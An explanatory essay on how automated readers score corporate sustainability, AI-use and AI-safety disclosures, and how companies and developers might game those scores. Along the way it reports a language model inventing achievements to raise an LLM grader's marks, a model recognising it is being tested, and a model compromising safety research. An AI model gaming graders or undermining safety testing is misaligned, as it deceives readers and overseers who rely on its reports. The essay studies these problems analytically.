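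### False, selective and vague claims

Suppose the pump maker's total emissions rose by 8% last year because it made more pumps. If it reports that total emissions fell, the claim is false. If it reports only that emissions per pump fell by 5%, the claim is true but selective. If it writes that it is "deeply committed to a greener future", the claim is too vague to be true or false.

Outright falsification, as in Volkswagen's diesel scandal, is unusual, according to *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 works on finding greenwashing in text. Milder forms of greenwashing are common. Australia's consumer regulator examined 247 businesses in October 2022 and found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them. Some of these businesses may not have intended to mislead anyone. Researchers disagree about whether greenwashing has to be deliberate, and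 a program can't determine intent from the text alone.

A program needs outside evidence, such as measured emissions, to catch a false claim, and a list of what the report should contain to catch a selective one. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body, supplied such a list in its 11 recommendations. Vagueness is the easiest problem for a text classifier to detect because it is visible in the text itself.

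### Measuring cheap talk with ClimateBERT

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured cheap talk in annual reports using ClimateBERT, a relative of BERT that they had trained further on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. In their slides, one reason they give for not using a keyword list is Cao and colleagues' finding that companies adjust their wording to algorithms.

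The method labels each paragraph in steps. It first picks out the paragraphs about climate. Among these it looks for commitments and actions, meaning targets for the future or steps the company has already taken. It then labels each of those paragraphs as specific if it gives clear, tangible details about the company, and as non-specific if it doesn't. The Cheap Talk Index is

index = non-specific paragraphs with commitments or actions ÷ all paragraphs with commitments or actions.

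"We will cut emissions at our main foundry by 30% by 2030" would count as specific, while "we aim to lead our industry in sustainability" would count as vague. If the pump maker's report has ten paragraphs with commitments or actions and six are vague, its index is 0.6. Adding dates and figures to four of the vague ones would lower the index to 0.2, whether or not the company meant to meet the targets. Deleting those four instead would lower it to 0.33.

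Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers about 1,500 large firms. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD's recommendations scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than others, depending on the controls used. So companies that had promised better disclosure made vaguer commitments, if anything, although the link was weaker from 2017. Companies that had set emissions targets checked by a third party were no less vague than others.

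The exception was companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses individual companies on climate. Their index was 4 to 6 points lower. This suggests that specific questions from someone with a stake in the answer lower the index more than a public pledge does. However, the investors chose their targets, and those companies may have differed in other ways.

Bingler and colleagues also conclude that companies that use more cheap talk increase their emissions more. They found this for total emissions from 2017 to 2020, but found no significant link over the whole period from 2010. Companies used more cheap talk when they had more bad environmental press, and more cheap talk in one year was associated with more bad press the next.

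### What the classifiers miss

The index depends most on the label that separates specific paragraphs from vague ones, a distinction people find hard to make. Calamai and colleagues point out that the annotators who labelled the training examples scored 0.17 for agreement on specificity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On this task, ClimateBERT reached an F1 score of 77, slightly better than the 75 reached by a much simpler model that only counted words. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items that the model finds; 100 is perfect.)

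Other classifiers have similar problems. Calamai and colleagues describe a test on marketing tweets in which swapping words or characters misled models trained to spot green claims. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) says that existing models typically rely on surface patterns that generalise poorly. If so, a company could change a model's label by editing its wording, just as it can change a word count.

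A more basic problem is that no dataset of verified greenwashing cases exists. Without one, researchers can measure how well a program finds vague commitments or cheerful sentences, but not how often it correctly identifies greenwashing. Building one would require experts to judge facts scattered across many documents, and anyone who published it could be sued for defamation.

Some detectors avoid the need for labelled cases by comparing a company's words with a rating of its performance. Motz, Hariharan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Green Facades*, computed a "Greenwashing Tendency Score" for 36 large German companies:

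score = 10 × tone × alignment ÷ (ESG rating ÷ 100)².

Tone measures how positive the sustainability report sounds, and alignment measures how closely its content matches the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Commercial agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. A high score means the report sounds better than the company's ESG rating.

In 2020 the average company had a tone of 0.25, an alignment of 0.37 and a rating of 82, which together give a score of about 1.36. If such a company made its report slightly gloomier, lowering its tone to 0.20, the score would fall to 1.09. To get the same reduction by improving its performance, the company would have to raise its rating from 82 to 92, which would surely cost more than editing the report.

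An added sentence can be rated negative without reporting bad news. Motz and colleagues found that their software rated a sentence about improving a "Fraud Risk Management Framework" as strongly negative because it contained the words "fraud" and "risk". A company could lower its greenwashing score by adding sentences like that one, but a fund that counts negative words would then mark it down. A company assessed by both programs would have to decide which mattered more.

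The rating is also an imperfect measure of performance. Calamai and colleagues review research that found higher ratings at companies that write more about these subjects or use more complex language. Those companies may perform better, but analysts may also be rewarding the writing itself. If so, a company could raise its rating and look less like a greenwasher by writing more.

### Dropping the label and keeping the subject

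The clearest recent change in the language of sustainability was a move away from its familiar terms, and machine readers don't seem to have caused it. Writing in 2026 for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Khrystyna Bochkay describes research with Thorsten Sellhorn and Katharina Weiß on a large sample of SEC filings. From 2024, American companies sharply reduced their use of terms such as "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They wrote more about "human capital management", "energy transition" and "supply-chain resilience", and often seemed to be discussing much the same issues.

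One interpretation of this, which Bochkay and her co-authors call "ESG camouflage", is that companies drop the label because it now hurts them, but keep telling investors about their climate risks because that information isn't worth hiding. The pressure was political. In the same filings, companies began to warn of anti-ESG laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, subjects that 10-Ks had hardly mentioned before 2024.

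The number of American companies formally using the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) fell after 2023, while use outside the United States kept growing. This supports the political explanation. Investors run programs on reports from many countries, so if companies had been responding to algorithms, use would probably have fallen elsewhere too.

By 2025, however, the depth of disclosure was also falling. Companies still covered many of the same topics but wrote less about them and described fewer actions. Bochkay says the evidence can't yet fully separate camouflage from a broader retreat. Her account gives no figures for the size of either change.

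The reason companies dropped the words hardly matters for automated detection. A program that counted "ESG" and "net zero" would have recorded a collapse in sustainability reporting in 2024, even though much of the information was still there. If companies later restored the labels but not the detail, the program would record a recovery. A program has to track the topics and how much companies say about them to avoid these mistakes.

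### Reports written by ChatGPT

A company can now produce a flattering report without a skilled writer. *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, 2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers at the University of Auckland. They asked postgraduate students to use ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement for an invented forestry company. Other students then rated these statements alongside three real corporate reports, without knowing which were which.

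The students found ChatGPT's statements more credible than the real ones and were more willing to invest in the company, even though they had studied sustainability reporting and greenwashing. However, a greenwashing detection tool gave the ChatGPT statements high greenwashing scores. The students' edits did not change how much greenwashing the tool detected.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the real companies, which had problems to admit. The invented forestry company had none, so its statement would sound cleaner whoever wrote it. The students also had no money at stake, and three real reports are a small sample. Still, the people most likely to become sustainability analysts did not distrust the text that the tool flagged.

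*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model would be less easily swayed. The study used answers that European companies gave in 2022 to CDP, which collects climate disclosures through a yearly questionnaire and publishes an "A List" of the best companies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers about emissions targets from 1 to 5. In a second scoring system, the model compared pairs of answers, and each answer's score was the percentage of comparisons it was expected to win.

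The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite the answers of 100 companies that were not on the A List. They told it that each company wanted to be on the list, and asked for more specificity, clarity and completeness, three of the qualities the grader was instructed to reward.

| Version of the answer | Average grade, 1 to 5 | Average win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2 |
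| Rewritten at the same length, without invented achievements | 3.20 | 50.8 |
| Rewritten at any length, without invented achievements | 3.52 | 58.7 |
| Rewritten without limits | 3.59 | 61.8 |

With no limits on its rewriting, the model freely made up facts. One company had written only that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%, and the rewritten answer added that it had already achieved 10%. No grader could detect that from the text alone. The second row comes closest to pure catering, because most of its changes improved grammar, strengthened verbs or added phrases such as "strongly committed". Its gain of 0.24 points shrank the gap in grades between these companies and the A List by about a third, while in the third row the gap shrank by more than 80%.

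The gap in win rates shrank less, by a quarter in one case and about half in the other. Pairwise comparison had separated the two groups more clearly to begin with, so a small improvement moved a weak company less far towards the top.

These figures probably overstate what honest rewording can do. The model sometimes invented achievements even when told not to, most often when it was allowed to write more. Some original answers were also in poor English, so clearer versions deserved better marks for clarity. But the rewriting made other answers worse for human readers, by replacing useful details with platitudes or burying them in buzzwords. The experiment also used only one small model, and a stronger grader might reward the rewriting less.

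The companies themselves changed nothing. Chuang and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet reported a company using a language model to greenwash, but they expected this to happen soon.

### AI claims in company filings

Companies can also inflate claims about technology in this way, which critics call "AI washing" when the claims are about artificial intelligence. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) measured how much of what companies write about AI describes AI they actually use. The study covers 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at some point in that period.

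A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A language model then labelled a passage as operational if it included the name of the company or one of its units, an AI technology, an application, and a statement that the technology was in use. For example, "We use machine learning to predict which pumps need servicing" would count, but "AI may transform our industry" or a plan to build a servicing tool next year would not.

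| Per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| Passages reporting AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Share reporting AI in use | 25.8% | 13.5% | |

The operational share therefore fell from about one passage in four to one in seven. In annual reports alone, the average number of AI passages per 10-K rose from about one to more than eight, and the operational share also fell. Most of the growth came from general or unclear statements. The share of passages about plans and pilot projects did not grow.

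The language model missed almost half of the operational passages, so Karasan corrected its counts using 1,000 passages that a human annotator had labelled, partly with AI help. The correction raised the estimated share of operational passages in both periods, but the share fell by about half from the first period to the second with or without the correction.

Companies also began talking more about AI before they reported using it more. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while operational ones stayed at about nine. The operational figure then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. An investor who measured adoption by counting mentions of AI would have seen a boom in 2023 that companies were not yet reporting.

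None of this proves that companies exaggerated. Karasan calls the pattern "dilution" because reports of real use increased but other material increased faster. Some of that material was useful, such as warnings about the risks of AI. The study also relies on companies' own statements, so it would count an invented servicing tool as AI in use. It doesn't test whether companies mentioned AI more because programs were searching for the term.

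Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, try to check whether companies' claims about AI are true. Their program compares what Chinese listed companies write about AI with their images, videos, patents, job advertisements and spending on research and computing. One manufacturer said that AI fully ran defect detection on all 12 of its production lines. Its video showed a person inspecting the parts by hand, and the company had no recent AI patents or AI job advertisements. This kind of evidence is much harder to fake than a sentence, so in principle the program should be harder to game than a count of AI-related words.

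### Do companies write for greenwashing detectors?

No published study appears to show that companies change their reports because a greenwashing detector will read them, or to test this directly. Cao and colleagues' work on negative words is still the main evidence that companies adapt to text-scoring programs at all.

Wen and Guo state that companies use generative AI to keep rewriting disclosures so that keyword detectors miss them. They cite a 2001 economics paper about decisions under uncertainty, which can't be evidence of this. Their robustness test doesn't show what real companies do either, because it simulated companies that added empty diagrams, filed dummy patents or advertised jobs they didn't mean to fill. They report that their program resisted these tricks better than earlier programs would, but they give no figures for how often the tricks worked.

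There is better evidence that investment funds game green scores, though they do it by changing what they hold rather than what they write. *How Mutual Funds Game ESG Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) warns that ratings based on quarterly snapshots of a fund's holdings are open to window dressing. Managers can make a fund look green on the snapshot dates and hold other assets in between. They can predict those dates, and the rating brings in investors' money, so two of the conditions for gaming a score clearly hold.

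It is less clear that they hold for text detectors. Most are research tools, and few companies may know about them or lose anything by scoring badly. The field is also young. Mirova's *Greenwashing, Sustainability Reporting, and Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes a literature review by Moodaley and Telukdarie, counts only 16 publications on AI and greenwashing from 2016 to 2022. But the rules of some detectors would not be hard to learn. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) uses the same ClimateBERT classifiers as Bingler and colleagues for a different purpose, and a company with access to them could test its own drafts.

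Researchers could check whether companies responded to ClimateBERT by comparing reports from before and after its release, as Cao and colleagues did with the 2011 word list. The results would be harder to interpret, because a lower Cheap Talk Index might mean that companies had made firmer promises, added trivial details to empty ones, or stopped making promises.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) develops a theory of "greenhushing", in which companies say less than they could about strong environmental performance because they fear accusations of greenwashing. An unreliable greenwashing detector would give them more reason to fear. Suppose a program catches 90% of misleading paragraphs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 50 paragraphs in every 1,000 are misleading, it will flag 45 of those and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the paragraphs it flags will be honest.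 A pump maker that had cut its emissions might then decide it was safer not to mention the cut.

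## Programs that already grade AI developers' safety documents

AI developers can look up a score for their reports, whereas few companies know how a greenwashing detector would score theirs. The AI Transparency Atlas, a program three researchers presented in December 2025, searches the web for what developers have published about their models and grades how complete it is. The researchers have published the scoring weights, and they describe a live dashboard where a developer can see its total score and the items on which it lost points.

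Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A program that looked for fixed headings would miss most of this information, so their program searches by topic.

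### How the Atlas awards points

The program works through a list of subsections, such as "Jailbreak", which covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards. (The paper reports 23 subsections, but its table of weights has 36 rows.) For each one, it queries a search service run by Perplexity, which returns passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then separately read the passages and assign a label: "detailed" for specific, substantive information, "mentioned" for something superficial or vague, or "absent" for nothing relevant. The program uses the majority label and adds up the points.

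| Section | Points | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Deception, hallucinations, jailbreaks and disallowed content, 4 each |
| Critical risk | 20 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 5; cyberattacks, 5 |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture, 4 |
| Model data | 15 | Training dataset, 7 |
| Intended use | 10 | Main uses, 5 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Inputs, outputs and token count, 2 each |
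| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, 2; software, 2 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | A single item |

Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total. A developer could imitate the process just as cheaply by giving a draft system card to three language models, asking them for the same labels and revising until all three returned "detailed". Because the Atlas searches the whole web, a developer could also raise its score by publishing a blog post, without changing the system card.

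### Full marks for a bad result

Suppose two developers test whether their models deceive users. One finds deception in 1% of conversations and the other in 30%, and both describe their methods and results fully. Each earns 4 points for "Deception Behaviors", because the label depends on how much a developer discloses, not on what its tests found. A third developer writes only that it takes deception seriously. It should get "mentioned" and a lower score, though the paper doesn't say how many points that label earns. A fourth developer writes nothing and gets zero, even if its model deceives users the least.

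This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, since a developer shouldn't lose points for publishing a bad result. But the total is a poor measure of safety. A developer that documented everything except critical risks, safety evaluations and mitigations could earn 51 points. Disclosing the token count earns 2 points, while disclosing the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, earns 1.

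The Atlas also shows developers where extra text would raise their scores most. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deception, or about three quarters. They lost 62% of the possible points on hallucinations and 58% on child safety. A developer could earn those points by running and publishing a serious test, but describing a weak test at length would be easier.

Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers may try to maximise the score. They expect the demand for detail and the three-way vote to make this harder, and they think comparisons with other developers and over time will expose selective disclosure. Comparisons should help with omissions, but the other two safeguards depend on language models telling substance from padding, and GPT-4o-mini gave companies' climate answers higher grades after rewording them itself. Mamirov and colleagues don't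 compare the Atlas's labels with human graders' labels, so it is hard to know how often documents labelled "detailed" deserve it.

A safety document can contain plenty of detail and still leave out what readers most need. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model. The card measures evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score that high means the awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. But according to the post, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results. A grader that looked for specific figures would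 still find them in this card. The Atlas has no item for evaluation awareness, so a developer that fully answered the criticism might gain no points for it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

People still assign the scores on an older scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities started it in 2023, and the standard report that Bommasani and colleagues proposed uses its 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which each indicator is worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

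| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The averages rose and then fell sharply, but they are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but companies could now fill gaps by putting new information in their reports. They did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise.

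In 2025 the researchers replaced most of the indicators, writing 55 new ones, reworking 36 and keeping only 9 unchanged. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the final stages of development. The average score would probably have fallen even if every company had published the same information as the year before. Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

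The index provides direct evidence that AI developers change what they disclose when they know the scoring rule. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. After the 2024 edition, Wan and colleagues reported that companies had developed internal processes for the index.

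The graders were people, though, and they had asked for the information. The response is therefore closer to the fuller footnotes that companies published under the XBRL rule than to catering. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search, so a score partly measures how much work a company puts into answering.

For the six companies that submitted nothing (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that people had overlooked, and missed information on 8 that people had found. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the answers were scattered over many web pages. People did better on training data and computing power, which usually required reading a few long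 documents closely.

The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but didn't answer the question. The team checked everything the agent found, and two people then scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time. A developer that wanted credit for an empty statement would try to write the same kind of passage that the agent wrongly returned. A person would have to accept that passage before it earned a point in the index, while acceptance by two of three language models would be enough in the Atlas.

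### Two scores for xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas, as do Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. In the 2025 index, it scored 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for last place.

xAI's score in the index was based on Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published in November 2025. Better documentation for the newer model could explain part of xAI's 66-point gap, but Meta's scores suggest that most of it has another cause. Both projects covered Meta's Llama 4, yet Meta scored about 80% in the Atlas and only about 30 in the index, a gap of about 50 points without a change of model. If the same differences in method affected xAI equally, they would account for about 50 of its 66 points, leaving about 16 for the newer model and anything particular to xAI. This is a rough estimate, because the Atlas's figure for each company is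 an average that may include several models.

Much of the difference in method comes from what each program grades. The Atlas gives 49 of its 100 points to risks, safety tests and mitigations, while the index has 15 indicators on risks and mitigations. The index covers many topics that the Atlas doesn't, such as a developer's five largest government contracts and the pay of the workers who produce its training data. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three points on the 34 indicators about resources. The Atlas also gives some credit for vague statements, while each indicator in the index earns either one point or none.

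### How well language models judge safety research

A developer's customers may care more about whether the tests in a report were good than whether the report is complete. They could also ask a language model to judge the tests. No study cited here measures how well models do this for system cards, but researchers have tested how well they judge plans for safety research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's estimate for another human expert is 77%.

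The experts found the task hard as well. Ten of them scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, and they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where an expert was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, too few to rank the models reliably, since each result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even on these pairs, which were the clearest cases, nearly every model performed close to chance.

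Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes would matter for safety reports too. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A safety report that repeated each item of a checklist and answered it neatly might benefit from the same bias.

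One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. System cards also differ from proposals because they report results that a grader can check for consistency. The experts' preferences are also only opinions about which research would turn out well.

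In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a task with clearer answers. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and had language models insert a flaw into each. The typical edit changed about 21 words in a description of about 1,050. A model then had to choose the sounder version twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. That is much better than the results on research proposals, even though the researchers had already removed pairs that some models found easy. However, someone grading a system card doesn't have a sound version of the same test to compare it with.

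The models sometimes chose the flawed version because it looked more specific, open or conventional. In one case, a model detected that captions leaked information the method shouldn't have had, but still chose that version because it disclosed the leak, while the other left the procedure unspecified. A developer might get similar credit for describing a badly designed deception test in great detail.

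### Who acts on the scores

A developer has little reason to edit its documents unless somebody acts on the score. Wan and colleagues say that the index's first edition influenced the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. But the five companies they scored that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell from 14 to 7 between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that refusing does them little harm.

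Developers cannot opt out of the Atlas. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index, but the Atlas graded it anyway, from public material. Machine reading costs so little that it is possible to grade every developer after every release, and these grades could matter more to developers if customers or journalists began to use them.

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compare 39 language models for German public authorities. They work at Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity-technology company, and say that authorities often choose models based on media coverage or country of origin. Their benchmark rates the transparency of each model's provider, along with the model's performance, energy use and tendency to invent facts. If a ministry used these ratings to choose a supplier, better documentation could help a developer win a contract. But MÖVE is a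 guide for buyers, and developers would have a much stronger reason to care about such a score if a regulator used it to decide whom to investigate.

### Safety statements in a share offering

Investors' programs already trade on company filings within seconds, and those filings now include statements about AI safety. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its filing, a Form S-1, goes into EDGAR like any 10-K. In an amended version of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

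Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported that, by the company's own measurements, AI had not yet doubled the speed of its development work for any sustained period. Both statements can be true, because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it, and the filing reported what the company expected.

A careful analyst with both documents could work this out. If a language model retrieved only the system card, its answer to an investor might be that Anthropic was still below the threshold, while an answer based only on the filing would be that the threshold had been met. A trading program would also need a rule for whether meeting the threshold was good news. Faster research could mean better products, but meeting a safety threshold could oblige the company to pay for more safeguards.

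The research on 10-Ks suggests that Anthropic has a reason to soften bad news, because it needs outside finance, and a reason not to, because investors can sue over material misstatements in an S-1. No study has yet tested whether programs trade on Anthropic's safety statements or whether the company chose their wording with programs in mind.

The filing could still affect how Anthropic writes its system cards. The company's lawyers will want the filing and the cards to agree, because a plaintiff could quote one to contradict the other. If the cards become more cautious after the share offering, a researcher comparing them with earlier ones might mistake the lawyers' edits for a response to machine readers.

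## How AI developers' safety documents have changed so far

Researchers and outside reviewers have begun to check AI developers' safety documents against earlier versions, competitors' documents and unpublished evidence. They have found promises that became weaker without a clear announcement, favourable summaries despite bad results, and disclosures of things developers used to keep private. None of this work isolates an effect of machine readers, and the changes have several other plausible causes.

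### Promises that changed between versions

Safety frameworks are the easiest of these documents to compare over time, because a developer revises the same policy instead of writing a new one for each model. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about their changes. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

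A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters what the developer is bound to do, for example by covering fewer models, loosening a threshold or replacing "will" with "may". Rewording at the same strength does not count.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn about each change. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which tells a reader that the schedule changed but not that the discussions became less frequent. Zhu calls a change like this partially announced. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it even as part of a broader class. The "silent revision rate" has two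 forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes.

Microsoft's revision contained 21 material changes. In its changelog, Microsoft announced three of them, partially announced five and left out 13. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 62% (13 of 21) on a lenient count, or 86% (18 of 21) on a strict count that includes the partially announced changes.

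Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The strict rate for all eight together was 64%, and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
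| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

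Long explanations of changes were not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict definition. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate of silent changes under that definition, with a 358-word account that listed six separate items. Accounts with more items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a general pattern.

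Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In revisions that came with an account of the changes, 70% of such changes were silent under the strict definition, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

Some of the changes the companies did not mention were important. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safety procedures. In the 2024 version, Anthropic promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of its changes. OpenAI had said it would continue to enable outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version of its framework left third-party testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none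 of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds, which had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open when it weakened its own safety document, stating in the changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

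The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, including 57 in Meta's revision. With these included, weakenings were just under half of all material changes. The frameworks could still have become less strict overall, because a new promise to hold a meeting doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause.

### How reliable the counts are

A Claude model helped sort all 710 commitments in a first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The results of three more runs of the same model differed from Zhu's often enough that 249 commitments needed another review. That review and the next one lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

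Two other Claude models sorted a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced the change, with a score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only person who sorted any commitments, and Anthropic, one of the developers under study, made all the models used.

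Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partially announced, and the finding that developers are quieter about weakenings depends on this distinction. Under the lenient definition, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that chance could easily produce. A cautious reading is that developers mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe strengthenings more clearly. The strict comparison also includes only 54 strengthenings. In Anthropic's first revision, the pattern was reversed.

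The rate also depends on how finely a researcher divides the text. If a changelog describes a change to "security requirements" and the researcher splits those requirements into ten commitments, that one vague line counts as ten partially announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%.

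Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five further revisions. Zhu counted these as fully disclosed and left them out of the 64%. As a check, Zhu traced one of them and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. If the other four were similar, including all five revisions would lower the overall strict rate to about 60%. But a redline doesn't identify which edits matter, and Anthropic published nothing stating whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened the commitment.

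Zhu's method would also miss catering. If a developer made a gloomy sentence cheerful without changing the obligation in it, Zhu would rightly record no material change.

### A reassuring headline and a worse result

System cards are harder to compare because each describes a different model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card Anthropic published in June 2026 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

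Simula's most serious criticism concerns safety results that had become worse. In tests by the British government's AI safety institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. It was also worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text the model reads. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula argues that it did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence warrants.

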